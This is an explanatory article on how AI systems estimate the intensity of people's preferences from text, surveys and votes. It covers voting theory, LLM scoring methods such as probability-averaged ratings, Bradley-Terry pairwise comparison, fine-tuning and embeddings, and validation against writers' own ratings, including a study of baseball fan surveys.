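# How AI systems estimate how strongly people care, and how far the estimates can be trusted

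## What is being measured when an AI system estimates how much people care

Preference intensity is how much an outcome matters to a person. Stance is the direction of the preference: for, against or neutral. Two neighbours can both oppose a new cycle lane, though one would sell their house over it and the other would soon forget about it. Ballots and polls mostly record stance. Some AI systems now also try to estimate intensity, or something close to it, from what people write, what they do on screen, or the answers a language model gives in their place. The number such a system assigns to a person is an intensity score. Online deliberation platforms, software that summarises public consultations, recommender feeds and AI delegates all depend on such estimates, though few of them display a figure under that name.

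### Three mild wishes against one strong one

Kendall and Carey (1968), in *The "Intensity" Problem and Democratic Theory*, illustrate the basic difficulty with an example of two couples choosing whether to play bridge, go to the cinema, listen to chamber music on the radio, or chat after dinner. Three of the four people have only a mild preference. The fourth, Mr Smith, is exhausted, can't face cards or an outing, and has listened to chamber music all afternoon. He would rather chat, and would join in anything else only grudgingly.

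Suppose the other three all lean towards the cinema. The group would then vote three to one to go out. Kendall and Carey observe that some theorists think Smith should obviously have his way, since the others would hardly mind giving in and overruling him may start a quarrel. But Kendall and Carey did not think an intense preference should win just because it is intense. The same problem arises in a whole country. They quote the political scientist Robert Dahl, who imagined a bare majority that slightly prefers one policy and a minority nearly as large that very strongly prefers another. Dahl doubted that anyone would want majority rule in every such case.

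Lagerspetz (2013), in *Intensity comparisons, the Borda rule and democratic theory*, finds three arguments in the literature for counting how strongly people care. Utilitarians want the choice that gives people the most satisfaction in total, which a head count cannot identify. Others appeal to fairness towards minorities who lose every vote, including the votes they care about most. The third argument starts from the economist Kenneth Arrow's proof that, with three or more options, no method of combining individual rankings can meet a short list of modest-looking conditions all at once. Using information about the strength of preferences, as well as their order, offers a way around this result.

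Many voting rules still leave out intensity, and their defenders give several reasons. The economist Lionel Robbins argued in 1932 that comparing one person's strength of feeling with another's is meaningless, because nobody can observe either. Some theorists accept that the comparison makes sense but object to using it, because it rewards greedy and meddlesome people as well as those who are badly affected. A practical objection is that nobody knows how to collect intensities from a whole electorate without giving up equal votes.

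Lagerspetz's discussion of the Borda count, a rule that awards points by rank, shows how easily a method can seem to measure intensity when it doesn't. Suppose 51 voters rank A first and B second among four options, while 49 rank B first and A last. Majority rule picks A. The Borda count picks B, by 249 points to 153, and so appears to protect a minority that strongly opposes A. Now suppose that the 51 regard everything except A as a catastrophe and the 49 barely mind what happens. The ballots are the same, so B still wins, even though the people who care most wanted A. The Borda count treats every step down a ranking as the same size, and the ballots contain no information about how large the steps really are.

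Designers of AI systems face the same choice. The Habermas Machine, built by researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere, drafts statements of common ground from participants' written opinions. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, explain that one of its models predicts how much each person would agree with each candidate statement. The system then converts those predictions into rankings, discarding the strength of agreement, and counts the rankings as in an election. An earlier version combined the strengths directly. Tessler and colleagues object that this approach assumes one person's strength of preference can be weighed against another's, and that it may reward participants who overstate theirs.

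### What the quantity is

In *Who cares?*, Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten (2024) represent a person's preference about a reform as a number, *u*, between −1 and 1. The sign of *u* is the person's stance, positive if they prefer the reform to the status quo and negative if they prefer the status quo. The absolute value of *u* is the intensity of the preference. People at −0.9 and −0.1 both oppose the reform, but the first opposes it more intensely. The closer *u* is to −1 or 1, the more likely the person is to make an effort to act on their preference, such as by voting or protesting. Researchers can't measure *u* directly and can only infer it from people's answers and actions.

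On this definition, intensity depends on how a reform compares with the status quo, so it can change when the status quo changes, even if the person's values don't. It also combines everything that moves people to act. That suits a researcher who wants to predict turnout, but it works less well for a public consultation, since someone with no money and no free evenings may care a great deal and do nothing.

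Social psychologists distinguish several properties that contribute to attitude strength, which the review *Attitude Strength* (2023) describes as what makes attitudes durable and impactful. *From Traces to Measures* (Simons, Wong and colleagues, 2024) uses three: importance (how much the topic matters to the person), certainty (how confidently the person holds the opinion) and moral conviction (how far the opinion connects to deeper moral values). It compares a distaste for anchovies with a deeply held opposition to capital punishment, which are both negative attitudes but have little else in common.

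These strands often rise together, but not always. A man can be certain that the town hall clock should have Roman numerals and not mind when the council chooses Arabic ones. A mother whose child's school may merge with another can lie awake over the decision without knowing which outcome would be better. The decision is important to her, but her certainty is low. The formal definition fails to capture this, because she leans neither way and her *u* is therefore near zero, even though she clearly cares.

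Moral conviction differs from both. In *The Psychology of Moral Conviction*, Skitka, Hanson and colleagues (2021) define it as the belief that an attitude reflects one's core sense of right and wrong. They treat it as a property of the person rather than the topic. Some people hold their view on abortion as a personal preference, others because their religious community teaches it, and others as a moral conviction. A shopkeeper fighting for the parking spaces outside the door may care intensely without making a moral claim. Skitka and colleagues warn researchers against using importance as a stand-in for moral conviction, because the two sometimes relate to other variables in opposite directions. The difference matters to anyone acting on a score, because people with strong moral convictions tend to resist procedural solutions to a conflict, while the shopkeeper might accept a compromise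 such as a loading bay.

Surveys can separate the strands by asking about each one. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) did this in *From SERPs to Sound*, using a seven-point scale for every question in an experiment on how search results and AI-generated podcasts change opinions.

| Quantity | What participants answered |
|---|---|
| Stance | How far they agree with a statement such as "Cell phone radiation is safe" |
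| Importance | "How important is your attitude on this topic to you?" |
| Certainty | "How certain are you about your beliefs on this topic?" |
| Moral conviction | How far they agree that their attitude "is connected to your core moral values" |

Even the importance question measures preference intensity only loosely, because it concerns a person's attitude rather than the outcome. A lifelong campaigner may care deeply about their opinion on a decision that will barely affect anyone's life.

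### Proxies, and the trouble with asking

Nobody can observe how strongly people care, so every estimate uses something observable, such as wording or clicks, as a proxy. Simons and colleagues contrast a thermometer with a Twitter hashtag. People built thermometers to measure temperature, so a reading has a known meaning. Hashtags and reposts are by-products of a platform, and a repost may signal either approval or contempt.

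A good proxy needs both reliability and validity. Reliability is how consistently a measure gives the same result when the question is repeated or varied, and validity is whether it measures what it is meant to measure. Reliability comes first in practice, because a measure that gives a different answer each time cannot track anything. But a reliable measure can still be invalid, like a bathroom scale that always reads four kilos too high.

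Simons and colleagues had a language model, GPT-3.5 Instruct, rate 4,063 tweets for importance, certainty and moral conviction, using several differently worded items for each. The items for each attribute agreed well, with reliability between 0.82 and 0.97 (0.8 is conventionally considered good). To check validity, they reasoned that tweets taking a side should show stronger attitudes than neutral tweets. Supportive tweets did score higher than neutral ones, but opposing tweets scored lower, significantly so for importance. The ratings may have captured something like warmth towards the topic, or taking a side may be a poor test of strength among opponents. The data don't distinguish between these explanations. The model is several generations old, so its ratings are no guide to what current models can do, but any model can produce ratings that are consistent without being correct.

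The obvious yardstick for such scores is a self-report, the person's own rating of how much something matters to them. Self-reports are informative, since people who call an issue very important act on their opinions more often. But Cavaillé and colleagues describe several faults. An answer has no consequences for the respondent, who never has to choose between issues, so a loyal party supporter can tick "strongly favour" on every issue the party cares about. People also use the scale differently. One respondent keeps "extremely important" for matters of life and death, while another ticks it for anything above mild interest, and both are recorded as caring equally.

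To find out how much the first two faults matter, Cavaillé and colleagues randomly assigned 3,551 US adults to one of three questionnaires on the same ten policies. The first asked how strongly people favoured or opposed each policy. The second also asked how important each issue was to them personally. The third used quadratic voting, which gave each respondent 100 credits to use on votes for or against the policies. One vote on a policy took one credit, two took four, and three took nine. Respondents could then give lottery winnings to campaign groups, and four months later some could write to their senators.

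Quadratic votes predicted action better than the plain strength question did. In the follow-up tasks, the slope relating answers to action was at least twice as steep for quadratic votes as for the plain question, while for the importance question it was at most 50% steeper. The follow-up sample was too small to distinguish quadratic votes from the importance question. On equal pay, nearly everyone gave the top answer to the plain question, so it could not show who cared more. When people had a limited budget of votes, the share of women rose steadily with the number of votes cast on the item.

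Even when respondents have a budget of credits, it is hard to compare how much they care. Two people who each spend nine credits on a proposal may care about it to very different degrees if one of them has little else to spend credits on. Simons and colleagues sensibly conclude that outside checks on AI scores, including human ratings, are also imperfect indicators of the same hidden quantity. When a score and a self-report disagree, either may be wrong. If they disagree in the same direction for most of a group, that is stronger evidence that the score is wrong, though a shared habit in how the group answers could also explain the pattern.

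### From a person's words to a collective result

The evidence AI systems use to estimate how much people care includes text, votes and engagement. Text is the richest, and public consultations produce a great deal of it. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, note that agencies struggle to find useful information in large numbers of often duplicated comments, and that language models can condense thousands of contributions into an overview. Behaviour is easier to collect. On deliberation platforms such as Pol.is and Remesh, it is mainly votes on other people's statements. In recommender feeds, it is engagement, meaning clicks, replies, shares and viewing time. Enríquez and colleagues point out that feeds built to maximise engagement favour posts that provoke emotional reactions. This makes engagement a doubtful guide to what people would call important.

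The remaining form is a digital twin, a language model given data about one real person and asked to answer as that person would. AI delegates apply the same idea to decision-making. *Habermolt* (2026) describes a public platform on which AI agents deliberate for their users. The agents are meant to have no perspectives of their own, so any conviction an agent adds or drops while deliberating misrepresents the user.

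All kinds of evidence pass through much the same steps. For example, a night-shift nurse might depend on a bus route that the council may cut.

1. She expresses herself, or doesn't. She types one line on her phone during a break, while a retired neighbour with a milder objection sends two pages. Public hearings already favour people with time, confidence and rhetorical skill, and written input can carry the same advantage over.

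2. The system turns her line into a stance and perhaps an intensity score. Many systems begin with an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar texts close together. *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (2026) gives a pair of sentences that are identical except that religion has "no place" in politics in one and "a place" in the other. A generic embedding rated them 0.87 alike on a scale that tops out at 1; a version adapted to the topic rated them −0.74. That failure concerns stance, which is normally the easier thing to read.

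3. The system fills gaps. Nobody votes on every statement, so platforms increasingly use preference inference: they predict votes that a participant never gave. Lequeu, Hafid and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy*, found that models with similar accuracy on individual votes can differ substantially in how well they preserve the overall pattern of opinion. Their benchmark covers votes, not strength of feeling.

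4. An aggregation rule turns everyone's votes, scores or texts into one result. Random mistakes about individuals tend to cancel here. A group bias, an error that runs the same way for most members of a group, does not. Tessler and colleagues single out people who struggle to articulate their views and people who write in non-standard English as the ones a model may misread.

5. The result goes back to the participants, who may revise it. In the Habermas Machine they write critiques of the winning statement and the system drafts again. The first drafts weighted majority and minority opinions roughly in proportion to their numbers, but the redrafts gave minorities extra weight. Tessler and colleagues also suggest showing people the model's predictions about them, so that they can correct what it got wrong. The nurse would have to find the time to look.

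## Turning free text into an intensity score

A system has to turn the nurse's one line about the bus route into a number before weighing it against anything else. Early work on reading preferences from text identified which option a writer preferred, but not how strongly. In *LLM-augmented Preference Learning from Natural Language*, Kang, Ruan and colleagues (2023) used language models to decide which of two universities each commenter on a college admissions forum preferred. One commenter recommended Berkeley if Duke cost more, and another recommended Berkeley outright. Both comments got the same label, but an intensity score has to distinguish them.

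### Asking for a number

The simplest method is to give a model the text, describe the quantity to be measured, name the two ends of a scale and ask for one number. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (Licht, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) compares this method with the main alternatives on three collections of American political texts. For each collection, earlier researchers had paid people to read texts two at a time and pick the more extreme one.

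| Texts | Quantity | Human comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 334 survey answers about immigration | Fear, anxiety or worry | 6,489 |
| 935 television adverts from the 2008 Senate elections | Negativity towards the candidates | 9,489 |
| 3,499 statements from congressional hearings | Grandstanding, as opposed to seeking facts | 38,348 |

None of these quantities is preference intensity. Fear of immigration comes closest, and its prompt is a useful example. It limited the rating to fear, anxiety or worry, with instructions to ignore whether the writer disliked immigrants or wanted them to leave. A prompt about intensity likewise needs to separate strength from stance. But a writer can demand closed borders without sounding afraid, so even a perfect fear score would miss some people who care a great deal.

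The models' scores bunched on a few values. On a scale from 1 to 9, Llama-3.3-70B gave most of the adverts either a 1 or an 8. Other models bunched on other numbers, and the models' scores agreed moderately at best, even within one model family. Licht and colleagues suspect that the training data causes the bunching, because some numbers appear in it far more often than others. In one large training collection, "25 percent" appears about five million times, against roughly one million for 24 or 26 percent. Finer scales make the bunching worse, because models asked for a score out of 100 favour multiples of five and ten.

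Because scores bunch, an irritated resident and a desperate one may both score 8 in a consultation. The wide gap between the 1s and the 8s may also reflect the model's tendency to produce certain numbers more than any real divide among the residents.

### Averaging over the scale

A language model does not simply settle on a digit. It assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, so every point on the scale has some probability. Direct scoring normally keeps the most likely digit and ignores the others. The alternative is to average them:

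score = Σ *s* × P(*s*) ÷ Σ P(*s*)

Here *s* takes the value of each point on the scale, and P(*s*) is the model's probability for that point. The division corrects for any probability the model assigned to tokens outside the scale.

Suppose two people write comments objecting to the closure of a library. For the first comment, the model assigns a probability of 50% to a score of 7, 30% to 8 and 20% to 9. For the second, it assigns 50% to 7, 30% to 6 and 20% to 5. The most likely score is 7 in both cases, but the averages are 7.7 and 6.3. *TrustJudge* (2025) proves in general that two different assessments can have the same most likely score but different averages.

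The averages also tend to agree better with people. Most of the evidence comes from models that grade the quality of other models' answers. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), the average beat the most likely score in 92 of 120 comparisons. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) also found that scores using the whole distribution usually did better. In the same paper, combining several models' distributions, with weights that depended on the example, beat the strongest single model in 12 of 16 test settings, though the average gain was small.

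Asking the model to reason before it gives a score tends to make the score worse, although reasoning helps with many other tasks. In the 2025 comparison, averages taken without written reasoning did better than those taken with it in 30 of 40 cases. Reasoning can collapse the distribution of scores, because once the written reasoning points to a 7, the model assigns little probability to a 6 or an 8.

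A very confident model has the same problem even without reasoning. On the adverts, Llama-3.3-70B's averages still clustered around 0, 0.9 and 1 after rescaling to run from 0 to 1. Its rank correlation with the human yardstick was 0.90, close to Qwen-2.5-72B's 0.92, but its typical error was 0.25, compared with 0.17 for Qwen. Scores like these are good enough for sorting comments so that the most heated come first, but not for adding together, because a sum depends on the distances between scores as well as their order.

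### Comparing texts in pairs

Human coders give steadier results when they say which of two texts is more extreme than when they place each text on a scale. A language model can do the same job, and a statistical model then turns its verdicts into scores. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each text *i* a score *z*ᵢ and assumes that the chance of text *i* beating text *j* is:

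P(*i* beats *j*) = e^*z*ᵢ ÷ (e^*z*ᵢ + e^*z*ⱼ)

The software looks for the scores that make the observed verdicts most probable. Take three comments on the library:

- A: "It would be a shame to lose it."
- B: "My children go every Saturday, so please keep it open."
- C: "I have no computer. Without the library I can't apply for jobs."

Suppose a model judges which writer in each pair cares more, 15 times per pair. B beats A 10 times, C beats B 10 times, and C beats A 12 times. Scores of 0 for A, 0.69 for B and 1.39 for C fit these results exactly. Raising e to those powers gives 1, 2 and 4, so the formula predicts that B beats A and C beats B in 2 out of 3 comparisons each, and that C beats A in 4 out of 5.

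Adding five to all of these scores would change none of the predictions, so C's score shows only that its writer seems to care more than the other two. An analyst can't compare it with a score from a different consultation unless some comparisons link the two sets of texts. The gaps between scores also partly reflect how consistent the judge was, not just how much more one writer cares than another. If C had won all 15 of its comparisons with each of the others, the best-fitting gap would be infinite, and the software would need a penalty to keep it finite.

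Models are also sensitive to layout. Licht and colleagues therefore presented every pair in four ways, swapping the order of the texts and the labels "1" and "2", and averaged the answers. In one of their examples, the model's probability of choosing the same text ranged from 0.30 to nearly 1 depending on the layout, and averaged 0.69.

Comparing every pair also takes far more calls than direct scoring. A thousand comments need a thousand calls for direct scoring, but they form 499,500 pairs, and showing each pair four ways would quadruple the number of calls. In practice a sample of pairs is enough. The human comparisons in the three collections matched each text with between 20 and 38 others on average.

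Pairwise comparison did beat plain direct scoring in these tests. Its advantage in ranking disappeared once direct scoring used averages and the prompt included five worked examples. The results for Qwen-2.5-72B, with five examples for both methods, show the pattern:

| Texts | Rank correlation, averaged direct scores | Rank correlation, pairs | Typical error, averaged direct scores | Typical error, pairs |
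|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration answers | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Adverts | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Hearing statements | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.29 | 0.19 |

The examples help small models most. On the immigration answers, adding them raised the correlation between the smallest Qwen model's direct scores and the yardstick from 0.63 to 0.81.

Pairwise comparison produced smaller errors on two of the three collections. This result deserves some suspicion, because the errors were measured against Bradley-Terry scores fitted to the human verdicts. A method that also produces Bradley-Terry scores will probably space the texts similarly, whether or not that spacing is right.

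The yardstick is also imperfect. On the immigration answers, experts' direct ratings correlated with it at 0.77, compared with 0.85 for Qwen-2.5-72B. Licht and colleagues then picked 60 pairs of answers on which the model and the yardstick strongly disagreed, and asked four people to judge them without knowing which method had favoured which text. The majority sided with the model in 41 cases and with the yardstick in one, and the other 18 had no clear winner. Two of the four judges had co-written the paper, and the judges often disagreed with one another, but those problems are unlikely to explain a 41-to-1 split. Some apparent model error is therefore evidently noise in the human labels. However, all these people were judging text as readers, so the results don't show how well the model agrees with the writers' own ratings.

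### Training on human labels

Fine-tuning adjusts a model's internal weights using labelled examples. When the labels are verdicts on pairs, the Bradley-Terry formula can serve as the training target. For each pair, the model scores the text that people ranked higher, *r*(*h*), and the one they ranked lower, *r*(*l*). Training then reduces:

loss = −log σ(*r*(*h*) − *r*(*l*))

The function σ converts the difference in scores into a probability, so the loss is small when the model scores the right text well above the other. After training, the model scores each new text on its own, without further comparisons.

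Licht and colleagues trained DeBERTa-v3-large, a model around a hundredth the size of the largest ones they prompted. With 2,000 labelled pairs, its rank correlations were 0.89 on the immigration answers, 0.89 on the adverts and 0.73 on the hearing statements. The best prompted results were 0.87, 0.92 and 0.66, respectively. On the hearing statements, 500 pairs were enough to slightly exceed the best prompted result. Training on numerical scores instead of pairs took more data and gave less stable errors.

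Fine-tuning an older model can still give more accurate scores than prompting a newer one. *DimStance* (Becker, Yu and colleagues, 2026) collected 7,365 texts on politics and the environment in five languages. Native speakers rated the attitude towards each of 11,746 targets on two nine-point scales: valence, from negative to positive, and arousal, from calm to active. Arousal is closer to intensity than anything in the three American collections, although a calm writer may care as much as an agitated one. Given 16 examples, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Kimi K2 had average errors of between 1.58 and 1.76. A fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B, an older model, had an average error of 1.32, but the weakest of the four fine-tuned language models did slightly worse than Kimi K2. Stronger models have come out since, so the gap may have narrowed.

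Part of the gap may come from the output format. The prompted models had to write their estimates as numerals, whereas the fine-tuned models produced a continuous value directly. *DimABSA* (2026), which applies the same two scales to opinions about particular aspects of a subject, also identifies predicting values through number tokens as a limitation.

### Measuring distance between embeddings

An analyst can also score text using embeddings, without asking a model for a number. The analyst writes a reference statement for each point on the scale, for example from "I don't mind either way" up to "this matters enormously to me". Software converts the statements and the comment into embeddings and measures how similar the comment is to each statement. It then turns the similarities into probabilities for the scale points, which the analyst can average as before.

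Maier, Rismal and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings*, tried this on simulated shoppers. They prompted GPT-4o to play consumers with a given age, income and other traits, showed it ideas for personal care products, and compared its answers with 9,300 real ones from 57 surveys. When they asked for a number from 1 to 5, the model typically answered 3, while most real shoppers chose 4 or 5. When they let it answer in words and scored the words against reference statements, the similarity between its spread of answers and the real shoppers' rose from 0.26 to 0.88, where 1 is a perfect match. The ranking of products improved less, from 80% to 90% of the best correlation that the noise in the human data allowed.

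A realistic spread of ratings was weak evidence of accuracy. When the team left out the shoppers' personal details with Gemini 2.0 Flash, the match between the spread of the model's ratings and the real spread reached 0.91. But the correlation with the real product rankings fell from 92% of the attainable maximum to 50%. The model gave 4s and 5s in realistic proportions, but its ratings depended much less on the product.

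*Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data* (2026) found that ratings made directly by language models had only about a quarter of the variance of ratings based on reference statements. Some of the extra variance in the reference-based ratings may be error, because on 69 test cases they matched the exact scale point 65% to 77% of the time, compared with 87% for Claude and 83% for GPT-4o. The wording of the reference statements mattered more than any other factor tested, and natural phrasing beat formal phrasing by 29 percentage points.

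*Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*, by Carter Blair, Ariel Procaccia and Milind Tambe, examines a deeper weakness of embeddings. Platforms would like to use the distance between a participant's opinion and a statement to estimate whether the participant would agree with it. To test what this distance reflects, Blair and colleagues built 875 triplets, each containing a participant's opinion, a rewrite that keeps the opinion but changes the words, and a rewrite that keeps most of the words but reverses the opinion. An embedding model passes if it places the original closer to the rewrite that keeps the opinion, which random guessing would do 50% of the time.

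| Embedding model | Real votes and ratings, before → after retraining | Conflict triplets, before → after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| sentence-T5-XL | 65.2% → 68.6% | 48.3% → 80.0% |
| e5-large-v2 | 60.4% → 63.0% | 26.7% → 78.7% |
| BGE-large | 59.2% → 61.1% | 6.3% → 32.8% |
| all-mpnet-base | 57.8% → 58.6% | 8.2% → 27.4% |

Before retraining, BGE-large scored the reversed opinion as more similar in 94% of the conflict triplets, yet it predicted real participants' choices better than chance. Blair and colleagues explain this by splitting the similarity between two texts into a part that reflects stance and values and a part that reflects everything else, such as topic, style and vocabulary. Ordinary similarity scores give the two parts equal weight. On a real platform, people who share a stance often share a vocabulary too, so the total looks like a measure of preference. In the conflict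 triplets, the text with the more similar vocabulary takes the opposite stance, and vocabulary usually affects the score more than stance does.

Blair and colleagues retrained the models on artificial triplets of the same kind to make them give less weight to shared wording. They stopped training early because a fully trained model would have begun to treat shared wording as a sign of disagreement. Where participants had already voted on a topic, a simpler method worked better: leaving sentence-T5-XL unchanged and fitting a small linear map to the votes. This reached 77.6% on real choices and 81.1% on the conflict triplets, and it needed only about 50 labelled triplets to outperform the general retraining.

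These results concern agreement rather than intensity. The paper's closest test of intensity is a comparison of similarity with participants' ratings of statements from 0 to 6. The correlations ranged from 0.25 to 0.44 before retraining and from 0.39 to 0.61 after it. But a 6 means complete agreement, and people completely agree with many things they hardly care about.

Retraining might even make intensity harder to recover, because it teaches a model to disregard phrasing, and people often show that they care through their phrasing. For example, "I'd rather it stayed open" and "you'll close it over my dead body" express the same stance with different strength. None of the triplets varies strength while holding stance fixed, so they can't show whether the retrained models still distinguish such sentences. Blair and colleagues advise against basing binding decisions on these embeddings.

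### A consistent score can measure the wrong thing

Most of these tests check whether a score matches what human readers see in a text. In the GPT-3.5 tweet study by Simons and colleagues, a careful procedure still produced a doubtful measure.

The team took 19 items from psychologists' questionnaires on certainty, importance and moral conviction, and reworded them to describe the author of a text, as in "This issue means a lot to the author". The model answered every item for every tweet on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", which took 77,197 prompts and cost about $15. The team used a third of the tweets to see which items belonged together, another third to measure reliability, and the last third to test validity.

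Seven items were dropped at the first stage because they didn't group with the others as expected. One was the only item that mentioned intensity, a negatively worded statement that the author "does not have very intense feelings about this issue". Dropping it was reasonable, since human respondents often have trouble with negative wording too, but selecting items for consistency removed the question closest to preference intensity.

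The surviving items produced the study's high reliability figures, although the highest figure in the results table is 0.95, not the 0.97 given in the text. Scores for the three strands correlated with one another above 0.62. This could be because the strands often rise together in people, but it would also happen if all three scores reflected a single overall rating of each tweet.

The problem was that opposing tweets scored no higher than neutral ones. According to the paper's text, their scores were significantly lower only for importance, but according to its table of coefficients, only for moral conviction. Emotional tone did not explain the results, which hardly changed after controlling for it. A crude comparison prompt, based only on whether the author felt strongly, gave higher scores on both sides but predicted stance only weakly.

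In a consultation on a cycle lane, scores like these would make supporters look more committed than equally committed opponents, and repeating the scoring would not reveal the problem. The remedy is to check the scores separately for each side.

Human readers can generally recognize strong opposition. In the English texts that Becker and colleagues collected, average arousal was 6.8 for positive attitudes, 6.5 for negative ones and 4.9 for neutral ones, as Simons and colleagues had expected. Newer models also come closer to human readers than the GPT-3.5 result suggests, and on fear and negativity they agree with people about as well as people agree with one another. But fear, negativity and arousal are not the same as importance, and a model that rates them well could still repeat the old mistake when estimating importance.

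### Choosing a method

The choice of scoring method depends largely on whether the practitioner can see the model's token probabilities. With an open-weight model they can, and the natural starting point is averaged direct scoring with a handful of worked examples, which takes little computation and ranks texts at least as well as pairwise comparison. Commercial services often hide the probabilities or show only a few. When Licht and colleagues used GPT-4o, the 20 probabilities it returned left out at least one scale point for more than 90% of texts. Its results on the adverts were still about as good as those of the open models. If a service shows no probabilities, asking the same question several times and averaging the answers is a reasonable substitute. Pairwise comparison is worth the extra model calls for a small batch of texts, particularly when plain scores cluster heavily on a few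 values.

Fine-tuning suits an organisation that runs similar consultations year after year and can pay for a thousand or more labelled pairs. The labels should measure how much the outcome matters to the writer, not how angry the writer sounds. Embeddings are best used for estimating agreement, ideally after fitting them to some votes on the topic. Intensity scores from embeddings depend heavily on the reference statements, so anyone using them should try several sets of statements.

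Researchers have not settled how long the scale should be. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100 and found that people and models agreed most closely on the 0–5 scale. Liu and colleagues found that the best range varied with the model and the dataset. A pilot on a few hundred hand-rated comments would be a safer guide than either result.

Scores should keep their decimals, whatever the scale. Herrera-Poyatos, Zuheros and colleagues (2026), in *Small Open-Weight Language Models for Crowd Decision-Making from Textual Opinions*, had models label 474 reviews of four London restaurants and 600 reviews of twelve in Madrid, from "very negative" to "very positive", ten times each. They averaged the labels to rank the restaurants. The labels measure sentiment about a meal, but the arithmetic would be the same for intensity. Rounding each review's average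 to the nearest label roughly doubled the noise from run to run. Rounding at every stage gave all four London restaurants the same score, "positive".

Turning labels into numbers also means assuming how far apart they are. Treating "very positive" as exactly one step above "positive" is a convention, and when the team moved the middle labels closer together or further apart, the winner changed for some models. An intensity scale that runs from "slightly" to "extremely" has the same weakness, so it is worth recalculating the result with different spacings.

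Extra runs of the model helped very little. With the five locally run models, the London winner stayed the same in 86% to 100% of simulations that redrew the model's answers, but in only 47% to 71% of those that redrew the reviewers. One to five runs per review were enough to bring the uncertainty from the model below a tenth of the uncertainty from the reviewers. After that, a council would do better to spend its money on hearing from more people.

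## Testing text scores against what the writers say themselves

A council can check its intensity scores by asking residents to write what they think about closing the library and to rate from 0 to 10 how much the closure matters to them. A model then predicts each rating from the text alone. The correlation between predicted and actual ratings shows whether the model ranks people in roughly the right order. The average size of the errors shows how far off the predictions are, and the average signed error, in which overestimates and underestimates cancel, shows whether they tend to be too high or too low.

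Most tests of scoring methods use outside readers' ratings rather than the writers' own, since readers are easy to hire and the texts already exist. This is a weaker test because a reader and a model work from the same words, so both can miss what the writer left out and be misled by the same phrase.

*What You Feel Is Not What They See* (El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost, 2026) shows how much a model's measured accuracy can depend on whose ratings it is tested against. The study used recordings of 273 natural monologues. The speakers rated their own feelings straight afterwards, and observers rated the recordings in short segments. A speech model trained on observers' ratings of podcasts agreed with these observers about activation, also called arousal, at 0.48, where 1 is perfect agreement, but with the speakers at only 0.03. The observers' agreement with the speakers was no better, at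 −0.04, and averaging the observers' ratings over each whole monologue didn't help.

The problem is milder in written posts. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) collected 729 posts from 123 American social media users, who marked which of 28 emotion labels applied to their own posts. Six people and five language models then labelled each post. Agreement with the writers ranged from 0 (the level expected by chance) to 0.45, depending on the emotion. The models matched the writers' labels better than the human readers did on most emotions, and they generally agreed with one another more than the humans did, but they still often differed from the writers. The study used 2024 models and measured the kind of emotion rather than its strength.

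Shu, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Fluent but Unfeeling*, removed the writer's own emotion word from about 33,700 Reddit posts and asked 14 models to restore it. The models seldom found the exact word, but the test is strict, because "scared" counts as wrong when the writer put "afraid".

### Ten thousand baseball fans

*The signal is the ceiling* (Hong, Potteiger and Zapata, 2026) reports a larger test, this one on satisfaction. It used surveys that five Major League Baseball teams sent out after games in 2025. Fans rated their overall experience from 0 to 10 and described it in their own words. The models received only the written descriptions. Hong and colleagues work for Dimension Labs, which sells text analysis.

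The researchers ran the same 9,961 surveys through four set-ups. In the baseline prompt, they asked the model only for the rating the fan would have given. In the customised prompt, they told it to look for an explicit overall verdict first, then weigh positives against negatives, and not to lower the rating much for minor complaints.

| Prompt and model | Exact match | Within one point | Average error | Signed error |
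|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, GPT-4.1 | 36% | 67% | 1.29 | −0.96 |
| Customised, GPT-4.1 | 39% | 69% | 1.22 | −0.83 |
| Customised, GPT-4.1-mini | 20% | 61% | 1.51 | −1.18 |
| Customised, GPT-5.2 | 32% | 67% | 1.38 | −1.09 |

The 69% is less impressive than it looks, because nearly half the fans gave a 9 or a 10, and guessing 9 for every fan would have come within one point 65% of the time. The average error and rank correlation give a better idea of what the model could do. The best set-up had an average error of 1.22, against about 1.9 for the best constant guess, and the predicted ratings had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the real ones.

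All four set-ups produced predictions that were too low on average. In the best one, 86% of the errors of two points or more were underestimates, as were 96% of the errors of five or more. This is partly because the scale stops at 10, so a rating of 10 can't be overestimated, and a five-point overestimate was impossible for more than four-fifths of the fans. But the model also tended to underestimate ratings between 5 and 8, where it had some room to err in both directions. Among fans who gave a 6, only 34% of the predictions came within a point.

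Hong and colleagues argue that the comment and the rating record different things. Fans write about whatever stood out, such as a queue or a blocked car park, while the rating sums up the whole outing, including the pleasure of winning. One fan described an exciting victory and a very unpleasant encounter with a vendor, then gave the day an 8, but the model predicted a 4. The fan didn't indicate how heavily the encounter weighed against the victory, and no prompt can recover information missing from the comment, so the text limits how accurate the model can be.

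To support its argument, the paper compares the effect of changing the prompt or model with the effect of the type of comment. Customising the prompt, or replacing GPT-4.1 with GPT-5.2, changed the share of predictions within one point of the fan's rating by about two percentage points. That share differed by 42 percentage points between comments with only positive keywords (86%) and those with only negative ones (44%). The second comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because fans who write only positive things usually give high ratings, which are easy to guess. Testing two prompts and three models from one company also can't establish the highest accuracy possible from these comments.

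Some of the error clearly comes from the model. Hong and colleagues suspect that models learn from online reviews to associate any complaint with a low score, and the customised prompt was partly meant to counter this. A simple recalibration would probably help more than the prompt. Where the model predicted ratings between 4 and 8, the fans' own ratings averaged 0.7 to 2.2 points higher, so an analyst with some real ratings could shift the predictions upwards without learning anything new from the text.

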